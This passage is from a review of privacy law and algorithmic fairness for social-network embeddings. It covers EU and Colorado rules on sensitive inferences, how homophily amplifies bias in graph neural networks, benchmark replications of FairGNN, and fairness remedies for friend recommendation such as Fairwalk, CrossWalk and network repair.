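The published package still contained changes that could affect embeddings. Under one of them, data would not necessarily be personal for a company just because someone else could identify the people in them. Vectors without names might then have fallen outside the GDPR when held by a contractor. European data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion in February 2026, and the member states rejected the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October, and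 White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data.

Another proposal would create an exception to Article 9 for special category data that appear incidentally in AI training. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes and supports the idea. White reports that the Council's position also allows sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards. A graph neural network trained on friendships might qualify, but whether the trait appears there incidentally is debatable. The platform collects friendships on purpose, and it cannot remove their correlation with religion the way it could delete a sentence about someone's faith from a text.

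The Council also wants to let companies rely on a "legitimate interest" when they process personal data for AI. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, argues in *AI* (2026) that this would let companies use decades of personal data without asking, including data about people who were never their customers. If so, training on contact lists would be easier to justify, although a legitimate interest does not by itself lift the prohibition in Article 9. None of this was law in late October 2026, and the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position.

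### Colorado's rule on inferences

Colorado generally requires a company to get a person's consent to process a "sensitive data inference" about them. The rules under the state's Privacy Act, which took effect in July 2023, define this as an inference that a company makes from personal data and uses to indicate a person's ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health condition, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. For people over 13, the company can proceed without consent only under narrow conditions, including that the purpose must be obvious to a reasonable consumer and that the company must delete the data and the inference within 24 hours of finishing the task.

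Under this rule, a company covered by the law would need Nadia's permission to label her with a religion, even though she cannot stop her friends from stating theirs. The definition applies whether or not the label is correct, and whether the data came from her or from her friends. However, Colorado's list does not include political opinions.

The rule is easier to apply than a broad reading of Article 9, because a company knows whether it has labelled its users, but it also covers less. A platform that trains embeddings to suggest friends and never tries to infer anyone's religion from them has probably made no sensitive data inference. The same may be true if it passes the embeddings to an advertising model that learns to show different ads to people in different parts of the network. The model could treat members of two religions differently without anyone having inferred a religion. Under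 C-184/20, however, a European court could still ask whether the embeddings were liable to reveal users' religion.

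## How homophily carries bias into predictions about people

A model that learns from data about people's friends can treat two groups differently if one group's friends have different records from the other's. Whether this counts as worse treatment depends partly on which measure is used.

### Two measures of unequal treatment

Suppose a careers site tries to predict who is qualified for a well-paid job and shows those people an advertisement for it. Let s be a person's group (0 or 1), let y be 1 if the person really is qualified, and let ŷ be 1 if the site shows them the advertisement. Studies of graph neural networks mostly report two measures:

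statistical parity gap = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |

equal opportunity gap = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |

The statistical parity gap compares everyone in the two groups, while the equal opportunity gap compares only the qualified people, so the two can differ. In the table, groups A and B each have 100 members, with 60 qualified in A and 40 in B.

| Who sees the advertisement | Shown in A | Shown in B | Statistical parity gap | Qualified people shown, A | Qualified people shown, B | Equal opportunity gap |
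|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who is qualified | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 0 points |
| 50 people per group, qualified people first | 50 | 50 | 0 points | 50 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 17 points |

Perfectly accurate predictions have a statistical parity gap equal to the true difference between the groups. If the share of qualified people is 20 percentage points lower in group B than in group A, the gap is 20 points. Whether that gap is unfair depends on why a smaller share of B is qualified. If employers used to refuse to train members of B, accurate predictions carry the effects of that discrimination forward.

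### How a 20-point difference can become 45 points

Now suppose the site doesn't know who is qualified, and shows the advertisement to anyone most of whose friends are. Everyone has 25 friends, and 80% of all links stay within a group. A friend of someone in A is then qualified with probability

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56,

and a friend of someone in B with probability 0.44. These averages are only 12 points apart. But the chance that at least 13 of 25 friends are qualified is about 73% for a member of A and 27% for a member of B, so the statistical parity gap is about 45 points.

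The equal opportunity gap is also 45 points, because friendships in this example depend only on the group. Qualified members of B have no more qualified friends than unqualified members do. The rule is right for about 55% of people, whereas showing the advertisement to all of A and none of B would be right for 60%.

The gap grows with the number of friends, because a larger sample makes the majority more predictable. It is 12 points with one friend, 22 with five and about 78 with 101.

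All of these figures assume that each friend's group and qualification are separate random draws. If the qualifications of any two of a person's friends had a correlation of 0.1, for instance because many of the friends took the same course, the gap with 25 friends would be about 26 points.

The gap widens here because of the cut-off at one half, but using friends' data can also narrow a gap. If the site showed the advertisement with a probability equal to the share of qualified friends, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 12. If 90% of A and 70% of B were qualified, nearly everyone would have mostly qualified friends, and the majority rule would produce a gap of less than 1 point. Without homophily, the majority rule would treat the two groups alike.

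The bias also depends on which trait linked people tend to share. The example has homophily in the sensitive attribute (the group) but none in the label (the qualification) beyond what the groups produce. Suppose instead that 80% of people's links go to others with the same qualification status, whatever their group. Predicting each person's status from the majority of their 25 friends would then be correct for more than 99.9% of people. The statistical parity gap would stay at 20 points, the true difference between the groups, and the equal opportunity gap would be close to zero. *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) lists the two kinds of homophily separately for each of its datasets, and warns that averaging over neighbours can worsen gaps where linked people tend to share the sensitive attribute.

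### FairGNN and the Pokec networks

A graph neural network learns how much weight to give friends' data and also uses the person's own profile, so its behaviour is harder to predict than that of a majority vote. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, measured both gaps on real networks and proposed FairGNN, a remedy that later studies use for comparison.

Two of the three networks, Pokec-z and Pokec-n, are the Slovak friendship networks on which Song and Palanisamy later tested Taipan. The models predicted a user's field of work, and the sensitive attribute was which of two regions the user lived in. About 95% of links joined users from the same region, compared with the 54% and 59% expected in the two networks if links had ignored region. The third network contains 403 NBA basketball players and their connections on Twitter. The models predicted whether a player earned more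 than the median salary, and the sensitive attribute was whether the player came from the US or overseas.

The table compares a neural network that used only profiles, the same type of network with DeepWalk vectors added to the profiles, a graph convolutional network (GCN), and a GCN with the FairGNN remedy. Accuracy is in per cent and gaps are in percentage points.

| Network | Measure | Profiles only | Profiles and DeepWalk | GCN | FairGNN |
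|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Accuracy | 65.3 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Pokec-z | Statistical parity gap | 3.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| Pokec-z | Equal opportunity gap | 2.2 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Pokec-n | Accuracy | 63.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| Pokec-n | Statistical parity gap | 3.3 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| Pokec-n | Equal opportunity gap | 7.1 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| NBA | Accuracy | 63.6 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
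| NBA | Statistical parity gap | 6.0 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| NBA | Equal opportunity gap | 6.1 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 1.2 |

The DeepWalk column is the most direct evidence that embeddings can carry bias into predictions. Adding the DeepWalk vectors to the profiles raised both gaps on all three networks and more than doubled the statistical parity gap on Pokec-n. It also raised accuracy by about 3 points, so the vectors held information about work and salary as well as region and nationality.

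FairGNN trains the GCN against a second network that is trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the GCN's vectors, and also penalises predictions that vary with the attribute. On Pokec-z it cut the statistical parity gap from 9.9 points to 0.9 while lowering accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, FairGNN itself depends on attribute inference. Only 200 Pokec users had a known region in training, so it first estimated everyone else's, with an AUC of 0.80.

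The NBA figures are fragile because the test set had about 200 players, some 50 of them from overseas, so changing the prediction for one overseas player moves that group's rate by about 2 points. The Pokec networks are much larger, but the experiments on them measure whether predictions of a person's field of work differ by region. A field of work is neither a reward nor a penalty, and nobody gained or lost anything from the predictions.

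### What later tests found

Three later studies reran FairGNN on the Pokec networks: *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024), *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025). Only the first included a model that didn't use the links, so the other two studies' results can't show what the links added. The table gives statistical parity gaps in percentage points.

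| Study | Pokec-z, no links | Pokec-z, GCN | Pokec-z, FairGNN | Pokec-n, no links | Pokec-n, GCN | Pokec-n, FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | 3.8 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 9.6 | 0.8 |
| Qian and colleagues | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Dong and colleagues | – | 10.4 | 2.1 | – | 14.7 | 8.1 |
| Sasaki, full networks | – | 6.3 | 6.7 | – | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Sasaki, samples of 6,000–8,000 users | – | 7.1 | 3.0 | – | 7.9 | 4.5 |

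Both studies that compared the GCN with the model without links found a larger gap for the GCN. Dai and Wang found a difference of about 6 points, but Qian and colleagues found only 1 to 2. On the NBA data, they found that links lowered the statistical parity gap from 4.0 to 2.0 points but raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.8 to 3.3. FairGNN usually reduced the gaps, but no later study matched its original results, and Sasaki found no benefit on the full networks. The gaps reported for newer methods are as small as those first reported for FairGNN. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025), for example, gives gaps of 0.7 to 1.4 points on Pokec-n. Like FairGNN's original results, these figures come from the people who developed the methods.

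Part of the disagreement comes from when researchers stop training. A model's predictions keep changing as it trains, and each study uses its own rule for choosing which version to test. Qian and colleagues applied four such rules to FairGNN on the NBA data. The equal opportunity gap was 1.0 points under two rules and 16.3 points under a third. The version chosen under the fourth had no gap of either kind because it predicted a low salary for every player.

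Predictions that hardly distinguish between people can make a model look fair on larger networks too. Sasaki built a network from Wikidata in which 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, and trained models to identify the politicians. The statistical parity gap was only 2.0 points for the GCN and 0.2 for FairGNN, but their accuracy (67.1% and 66.5%) was about the same as calling everyone a politician (66.8%). FairSIN, another method meant to reduce bias, had an accuracy of 73.0% and a gap of 21.1 points.

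Sasaki's network from YAGO, a database of facts about notable people, looks much more like the worked example because its links closely follow both nationality and occupation. The links are relationships such as parent and child or siblings. The models predicted whether a person worked in politics, government or education rather than in the arts, and the sensitive attribute was whether the person came from a Western country. By Sasaki's counts, 49% of Western and 47% of non-Western people worked in the first set of fields. The GCN's predictions for the two groups differed by 24.4 points, about 12 times the true difference of 2 points. However, profile data could also explain the gap, since there is no comparison that leaves out the links.

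### Datasets without social ties

Many studies of fairness in graph neural networks use three datasets called German, Recidivism (or Bail) and Credit. All three began as tables of people with no links between them. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) turned them into networks by linking any two people whose records were similar enough. In German, for instance, two bank clients are linked if their similarity is at least 80% of the highest value.

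These links add no information, since anyone could compute them from the table. Qian and colleagues compared a GCN with a neural network that ignored the links. On German, the two were about equally accurate, but the statistical parity gap between women and men was 36.7 points for the GCN and 7.3 for the other network. On Recidivism, where the sensitive attribute is race, the links lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 84.5% and raised the gap from 0.8 to 7.4 points. On Credit, they lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 73.6% and raised the gap between age groups from 2.3 to 11.5 points. The network without links also beat FairGNN on most of these measures.

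*Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) had already reported that a model without links did well on Recidivism and Credit, and gave the same explanation. Sasaki calls datasets like these essentially non-graph. The results are still a warning for a bank that links similar customers, because the links widened the gaps without improving accuracy. But two people with similar payment records may never have met, so a method's success on this data is weak evidence of how it would handle friendships.

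Datasets from real networks also have problems. Loveland and Koutra (2024) report in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* that several datasets exist in different versions with missing documentation, and that the standard Pokec samples keep only a small fraction of the labels. Published homophily figures for Pokec conflict. Dai and Wang found that 95% of its links join users in the same region, while Sasaki gives 46% to 59% for region and about 95% for field of work. Sasaki's two columns may have been swapped, because Dai and Wang's figure comes directly from link counts.

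Researchers still use these datasets despite the criticism. *Grad2Fair* (2026) tests on Recidivism and suggests that its method does poorly there with one type of network because the dataset's links lack the rich structure of a social network.

### Networks of real ties

Qian and colleagues collected two Twitter follower networks to get better data. In the Sport network, the models predicted whether a professional athlete played basketball or baseball, and the sensitive attribute was race. In Occupation, they predicted whether a user worked in computer science or psychology, and the sensitive attribute was gender. The model without links used only the text of people's tweets. The "true difference" in the table follows from the number of people in each group and field. All figures are in percentage points.

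| Data | True difference | Statistical parity gap, no links | Statistical parity gap, GCN | Equal opportunity gap, no links | Equal opportunity gap, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport, race | 86 | 30.4 | 81.1 | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Occupation, gender | 34 | 21.4 | 25.2 | 13.1 | 16.0 |

Race and sport almost coincide among the players in the Sport dataset, so even a perfect model would have a statistical parity gap of 86 points. The links brought the GCN's gap close to that by raising its accuracy from 67% to 95%, and its equal opportunity gap fell. Qian and colleagues present the higher statistical parity gaps as evidence that the links amplify bias, which is misleading for Sport.

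About 95% of the links in Sport join athletes with the same label (their sport), as do 78% of the links between athletes of different races. A Black baseball player is therefore linked mostly to other baseball players, so the GCN can classify him correctly even though most Black athletes in the data play basketball.

The result for occupation is more worrying, though modest. The GCN's statistical parity gap was larger than that of the model without links but smaller than the true difference, so whether the links "amplified" the gap depends on which of the two is the baseline. The share of actual computer scientists whom the GCN recognised differed by 16 points between women and men. The difference was already 13 points in predictions from tweets without links, and the 3-point increase is about as large as the variation between training runs.

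Simulated data make it easier to separate bias in the features from bias in the links. *MAPPING* generated networks with two sensitive attributes and made the features, the links, both or neither depend on those attributes. The table shows the statistical parity gap, in percentage points, of a two-layer graph neural network.

| What depends on the attributes | First attribute | Second attribute |
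|---|---|---|
| Neither, or only weakly | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Features | 29.2 | 15.4 |
| Links | 11.9 | 35.9 |
| Features and links | 11.6 | 35.8 |

*MAPPING* concludes that features are the main source of bias and links a secondary one, based on a score that combines the two sensitive attributes. For the second attribute, however, biased links alone produced more than twice the gap that biased features did. In the simulated networks, 80% of links joined people who shared the second attribute, compared with 67% for the first, so the stronger homophily coincided with the larger effect. The simulation does not show which source matters more on real platforms.

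A network's average homophily can also hide unequal treatment of people with unusual friends. Loveland and Koutra analysed a simplified model trained on data in which everyone in one group had one label and everyone in the other group had the other label. They derived the expected difference in score between two people with the same true label but different groups. If everyone has d friends, a share h of all links join people with the same label, and the two people's own share is h + α, this difference is proportional to

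(1 + d(2h + 2α − 1)) / (1 + d(2h − 1)).

With 25 friends and an h of 0.8, the ratio is 1 for people with a typical mix of friends. It rises to 1.6 if all their friends share their label, falls to 0.4 if 60% do, and reaches −1.5 if none do. A negative ratio means the model favours the other group. A fairness test that averages over the whole network could miss this, because the two directions partly cancel. In experiments on real networks, Loveland and Koutra found that unfairness increased by up to 24% for people whose friendships differed from those in the training data. One of these experiments predicted students' majors, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

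Other studies have found that the pattern of links can reduce bias as well as increase it, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call reconciling these findings an open problem. In the worked example, the effect depends on whether links follow the group or the label and on where the cut-off lies, which may be one reason the findings differ.

### Advertising and lending

The best-known evidence from a system in real use, rather than a benchmark, concerns a Facebook tool that took an advertiser's list of customers and found similar users. In 2019, Facebook settled lawsuits over discriminatory advertising and agreed to offer a modified version for housing, job and credit advertisements that did not use gender, age, postcode and some other traits. Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University and his colleagues gave both versions lists of people skewed towards one gender or age group. The modified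 version's audiences were skewed in the same direction, and nearly as strongly as the original's. Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to withdraw the modified version in 2022 in a settlement with the US Justice Department.

The audit shows that removing protected traits from a real system's inputs can leave its outputs skewed, but not that friendships or embeddings caused the skew. Facebook also knew which pages people liked and what they clicked on, and the researchers could see only the input lists and the resulting audiences. Likes alone could explain a skew by gender, since Kosinski and colleagues predicted gender from them with an AUC of 0.93.

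Evidence on lending is even less direct. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data*, write that using social networks in credit scoring has led to discriminatory decisions, and Dong and colleagues mention racial disparities in loan rejections. Both groups cite earlier work, and neither tested a lender's system.

An outside audit is unlikely to show how friendship embeddings affect each group's results, because outsiders cannot remove the embeddings from the system. A company could test this by running the same system with and without them and comparing the results for each group. VK's two-week experiment on friend recommendations had a similar design, but it compared two rankers by the number of friends people added.

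## Friend recommendation and separation between groups

Friend suggestions influence whom people meet, so a recommender that mostly suggests people from a user's own group can keep groups apart. Under homophily, a recommender can do this without data on group membership, just by suggesting people with similar vectors.

### How a recommender scores a possible friendship

The simplest score for a possible friendship is the dot product of the two people's vectors. *FairEGM* (Current, He and colleagues, 2022) converts this score into a probability with the logistic function and predicts a link when the probability exceeds 0.5. Other systems use cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, or train a classifier on the pair of vectors.

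In the earlier example of two equal groups with 80% of links inside them, one coordinate of the embedding was +0.53 for one group and −0.53 for the other. That coordinate adds 0.28 to the score of any pair in the same group and subtracts 0.28 from that of any mixed pair. Suppose the other coordinates add a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.56. About 87% of the top 10% of candidates, and about 95% of the top 1%, would then belong to the user's own group. A platform that shows only the highest-scoring candidates could therefore make its suggestions more one-sided than users' existing friendships.

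Scores that don't use embeddings have the same tendency. Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *FairSNA*, removed about a tenth of the friendships from a network of 17 girls and 9 boys at a Dutch school, then scored each removed friendship by how many friends the two pupils shared. Removed friendships between a girl and a boy scored lower than those between two pupils of the same gender.

### Dyadic fairness

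Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Dyadic Fairness*, apply statistical parity to pairs of people instead of individuals. A recommender satisfies dyadic fairness if

P(link predicted | same group) = P(link predicted | different groups).

Suppose a network has 900 members in a majority group and 100 in a minority group. They form 409,500 same-group pairs and 90,000 mixed pairs. A recommender that suggests 4,095 same-group pairs and 900 mixed pairs is dyadically fair, because it suggests 1% of each type.

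If the score is a dot product and the groups are large and equal in size, the average same-group score exceeds the average mixed score by half the squared distance between the groups' average vectors. In the example with coordinates of ±0.53, the difference is 1.06²/2, or 0.56. Li and colleagues prove a more general bound, which also shrinks to zero as the average vectors converge. But a probe may still tell the groups apart when their average vectors are the same, so dyadic fairness does not show that the attribute is hidden.

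Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) point out in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* that dyadic fairness can also conceal unequal treatment. In the network of 1,000 people, only 4,950 of the same-group pairs consist of two minority members. A recommender could suggest none of these and still meet the requirement, reaching a rate of 1% by suggesting slightly more majority pairs. Dyadic fairness also ignores the order of suggestions, so the mixed pairs could all be at the bottom of the list, where few users look.

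Mattos and colleagues propose a measure that treats majority, minority and mixed pairs separately. At each position k in the ranking, it compares the mix of pairs so far with the mix among existing links and weights the difference by 1/log₂(k + 1). The top position therefore has a weight of 1 and the third 0.5. Their re-ranking method, MORAL, fills each position with the type of pair that brings the mix closest to the target.

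Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, found errors in the published code, including a target calculated from people's labels instead of the types of link. After correcting the errors, they confirmed the main results. They also warn that a good score means only that the recommender has preserved the existing pattern of links. For example, in a network with two equal groups and 80% of links inside them, suggestions score best on this measure when 80% are in-group, while dyadic fairness requires about 50%.

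### Whether equal rates help minorities

Recommending every type of pair at equal rates can conflict with what members of a minority want. In the network of 1,000 people, only about 10% of a minority member's suggestions would then come from the minority. If half of that person's friends belong to the minority, this is a far smaller share than the person chooses without recommendations. *On Dyadic Fairness* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) argues that many members of marginalised communities feel isolated offline and go online to find others like themselves. It adds that suggesting hostile users to them can cause psychological harm and violate their privacy.

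Current and colleagues partly accept this objection. They agree that favouring some demographics can strengthen minority communities and that equal rates are unsuitable in such cases, but they defend equal rates as a useful goal for general recommendations. Another reply is that existing friendships don't show what people would choose if they had met different people. This reply is convincing where homophily comes from lack of opportunity, but friendship data alone rarely show whether this is the case.

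Whether more mixed friend suggestions help also depends on the network's purpose. Mattos and colleagues cite research in which closed male networks left white women with about a third fewer job leads. Suggesting more connections between groups could help on a professional network, but on a site for gay teenagers it could make it harder for them to find one another.

A possible compromise is to count only pairs who are friends and require the recommender to recognise mixed and same-group friendships at equal rates. This is the pairwise version of equal opportunity, and Li and colleagues tested similar measures. This approach allows for people's preferences, but it also treats existing friendships as correct, including those that reflect past segregation. Equal suggestion rates avoid that problem but don't ensure that the suggestions are equally good. A recommender could suggest suitable friends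 within groups and, at the same rate, random strangers from other groups.

### The feedback loop

When users accept suggestions, the new friendships become training data for the next embedding. Suppose accepted suggestions replace one link in ten in the network with 80% in-group links, and 95% of them are in-group. The in-group share rises to

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.815.

The eigenvalue of the direction that separates the groups then rises from 0.60 to 0.63, so the next embedding will tend to separate them slightly more. If only 80% of accepted suggestions were in-group, the in-group share of friendships would not change. Recommendations increase separation only if the friendships they create are more often in-group than the ones they replace.

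Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, simulated this loop in a network with three groups. They estimated the current rates of interaction within groups, λ(within), and between groups, λ(between), and measured separation as

λ(within) / (λ(within) + λ(between)).

This measure responds quickly when a recommender changes people's behaviour, unlike the share of all links so far. With a graph convolutional network trained once, it was 0.75. Retraining the model halfway through raised it to 0.80, and the gap between same-group and mixed prediction rates grew from 37 to 43 percentage points. With node2vec, separation rose only from 0.63 to 0.65, which is within the variation between runs. The loop's strength therefore seems to depend heavily on the embedding method, though this was a synthetic network with simulated users.

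### Minority visibility

Recommendations can also change how visible a minority is. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) defines this visibility as the minority's share of the highest-ranked people in the network. The researchers simulated networks of 1,000 people with directed links, like follows on Twitter. The minority made up 30% of people in most runs, and each group's homophily ranged from a strong preference for the other group to a strong preference for its own.

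Ferrara and colleagues compared five recommenders. Four worked directly on the links, for instance by suggesting people two steps away, and the fifth suggested the person with the most similar node2vec vector. In each round, every person followed the recommender's top suggestion and dropped a random existing link. After 30 rounds, each recommender had created about as many links as the network started with.

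The recommenders were most likely to reduce minority visibility when each group preferred to follow the other. A likely reason is that majority members in such a network mostly follow minority members, who mostly follow majority members, so the people two steps away from a majority member are mostly in the majority too. All five recommenders made the network more tightly knit, and all except node2vec favoured people who were already popular. Node2vec made the distribution of followers more equal.

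The effect of the minority's size depended on homophily. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which repeats these results, reports runs with minorities of different sizes. When only the majority preferred its own group, the minority's size had almost no effect on its final visibility. When both groups did, node2vec and a recommender based on shared follows raised the visibility of larger minorities more than that of smaller ones, but the other three recommenders did not. These results come from runs in which everyone accepts every suggestion, so they show how a recommender can change a network but not how quickly this would happen on a real platform.

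Minorities can lose visibility even without a recommender. *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) found that a minority's visibility is not proportional to its size and changes unevenly as homophily increases. According to the review *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022), a minority can be worst off at moderate homophily, when its members have fewer links to the majority but lack the links to one another that make up for this at higher homophily. A remedy that only partly integrates a tightly knit minority with the majority could therefore leave its members with fewer links than before.

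### Fairwalk

*Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) tries to reduce separation by changing the random walks that node2vec learns from. At each step, the walk first chooses at random among the groups represented in a person's friend list, then chooses a friend within that group. For a user with nine in-group friends and one outside friend, the probability of crossing to the other group rises from 10% to 50%, which makes the outside friend nine times as likely to be chosen as any particular in-group friend. The probabilities stay the same for a user with no outside friends.

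Rahman and colleagues tested Fairwalk on Instagram users who followed each other. The data covered 82,607 users in Los Angeles with 482,305 links, and 53,902 users in London with 165,184 links. They measured bias partly by the variance in suggestion rates between types of pair, such as woman to man. Fairwalk reduced this variance by 61% for gender and 68% for race in Los Angeles, and by 91% and 61% in London. Variance squares the differences, so a 61% reduction means the standard deviation of the rates fell by about 38%.

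Another measure compared each group's average share of a user's suggestions with an equal split, which is one third each for three races. The Los Angeles figures imply these shares, using the paper's racial categories:

| Group | Share of users | Share of node2vec suggestions | Share of Fairwalk suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 22% | 22% | 28% |
| Caucasian | 72% | 72% | 62% |
| Asian | 6% | 6% | 10% |

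On average, node2vec already suggested users of each race in proportion to their numbers. The measure counts this as bias because the groups differ in size. These averages could still hide separation if users mostly saw suggestions for people of their own race. However, homophily was fairly weak in these data. In Los Angeles, 65% of friendships joined people of the same race, compared with about 57% expected by chance, so the test provides little evidence of how Fairwalk performs in strongly divided networks.

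Fairwalk's precision and recall were always lower than node2vec's, but Rahman and colleagues show the difference only as curves. They argue that some loss is unavoidable because they scored the suggestions against existing friendships, which are biased.

### CrossWalk

Fairwalk has no effect on walks deep inside a group until they reach someone with outside friends. Khajehnejad and colleagues designed CrossWalk to steer walks towards such people. It first runs ordinary walks from each person u and calculates m(u), the share of people on them who belong to other groups. It then replaces the weight w(v,u) of each link from v to u. If u belongs to v's group, the new weight is

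(1 − α) × w(v,u) × m(u)^p / Σ w(v,z) × m(z)^p, with the sum over v's friends z in that group.

If u belongs to another group c, it is

(α / R) × w(v,u) × m(u)^p / Σ w(v,z) × m(z)^p, with the sum over v's friends z in group c.

R is the number of groups, other than v's own, that v's friends belong to. α sets the probability that a walk leaves the group when it is at someone with friends both inside and outside it, and p sets how strongly walks favour people near a group boundary.

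In the toy network, the Spanish speakers are Ana, Ben and Carla, and only Carla has a friend outside the group. With two-step walks, m is about 0.19 for Carla and 0.06 for Ben. Ana is friends with both, so an ordinary walk goes from her to Carla half the time. CrossWalk with p = 1 raises this to 77%. If α is 0.5, CrossWalk has a 38% probability of going from Ana to Dan in two steps, compared with 17% for an ordinary walk and 25% for Fairwalk. But if more than half of a person's friends were outside the group, the same α would make a walk less likely to cross from that person to another group than an ordinary walk.

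For link prediction, Khajehnejad and colleagues measured the variance in accuracy between types of link. This shows whether the predictor works equally well for same-group and mixed pairs, but not whether it suggests them equally often. One dataset had 441 Facebook users at Rice University, split into students aged 20 and those aged 18 or 19. The other had 3,560 Twitter users, of whom 2,598 were politically neutral, 782 liberal and 180 conservative. CrossWalk reduced the variance more than Fairwalk on both datasets. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe its decrease in accuracy as slight, but they give these results only as charts. The age groups are a weak test of harm, since students a year or two apart are unlikely to face much discrimination over age.

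The feedback loop may undo the benefit, so a method that reduces bias in one snapshot of a network can still lead to a more divided network later. In Perez and colleagues' simulation, retraining CrossWalk raised separation from 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 for retrained node2vec. FairDrop, which randomly removes links during training but removes in-group links more often, did better, and its separation fell from 0.63 to 0.61 after retraining.

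### Repairing the network

Laclau, Redko and colleagues (2020), in *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport*, change the adjacency matrix before any embedding method uses it. They treat each person's row as a point and use optimal transport to match the two groups' points so that the total squared distance between matches is as small as possible. They then move each row part of the way towards its match, so that the two groups' rows become alike.

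In the toy network, one of the optimal matchings pairs Ana with Dan, Ben with Eva, and Carla with Femi. Ana's friends are Ben and Carla, while Dan's are Carla, Eva and Femi. After the repair, Ana and Dan have identical rows, with a full-strength link to Carla and half-strength links to Ben, Eva and Femi. Nobody could tell from these rows which of them speaks Spanish. A milder version of the repair adds a penalty that keeps people with similar friends similar afterward.

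Laclau and colleagues tested both versions with node2vec on networks of linked political blogs, Facebook friendships and research co-authorships. The sensitive attributes were political leaning, gender and continent. The rate ratio in the table is the prediction rate for mixed pairs divided by the rate for same-group pairs, so a ratio of 1 means dyadic fairness.

| Network | Measure | node2vec | Fairwalk | Full repair | Gentler repair |
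|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | Link prediction, AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Blogs | Rate ratio | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Blogs | Inferring politics, AUC | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Facebook | Link prediction, AUC | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Facebook | Rate ratio | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Facebook | Inferring gender, AUC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Co-authors | Link prediction, AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
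| Co-authors | Rate ratio | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Co-authors | Inferring continent, AUC | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the blog and co-author networks, full repair brought the prediction rates much closer together than Fairwalk did, but made link prediction considerably less accurate. In the co-author network, it overcorrected, giving mixed pairs the higher rate. Fairwalk doubled the rate ratio in the blog network without reducing accuracy, but the ratio remained far below 1. It changed nothing in the co-author network, perhaps because many researchers there have no co-authors on other continents. On Facebook, where the ratio was already 0.80, Fairwalk reduced accuracy substantially and improved the ratio little.

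The Facebook AUC of 0.64 is better than chance, so the embeddings contain some information about gender, though not much. This helps settle a question that Duddu and colleagues' test on a Facebook network of the same size left open.

Repair is difficult to apply to large platforms. Saxena and colleagues note that it needs the entire network in advance, so it is unsuitable for large networks that change constantly. It also replaces a sparse table with a denser one, which is a serious problem for a network as large as VK's.

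Fairwalk, CrossWalk and link repair all require data on which group each person belongs to. Rahman and colleagues didn't have this information, so they used face-analysis software to guess users' gender and race from their profile pictures. They kept only users whose predictions had fairly high confidence scores. A platform that copied this approach to reduce racial separation would first have to infer its users' race, and any mistakes would steer the walks towards the wrong people.

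## Removing an attribute from the vectors

Fairwalk, CrossWalk and link repair mainly target friend suggestions. A company that also uses its vectors to rank content or flag accounts would have to check each use separately. Removing the attribute from the vectors could cover every use at once. The aim is invariance, meaning that a person's vector is statistically independent of the attribute, so the mutual information between them is zero.

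Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, illustrate the aim with a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". A user who presses it expects recommendations that don't depend on their gender. Enforcing this separately for millions of possible recommendations is impractical. But if the system's only information about the user is their vector, making that vector invariant to gender is enough.

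### What invariance guarantees

If the vectors are independent of gender, women's and men's vectors follow the same distribution. Any yes-or-no prediction made from the vector alone is therefore positive for the same share of women and men, so the statistical parity gap is zero. A friendship score computed from two such vectors likewise has the same distribution for same-group and mixed pairs, which satisfies dyadic fairness.

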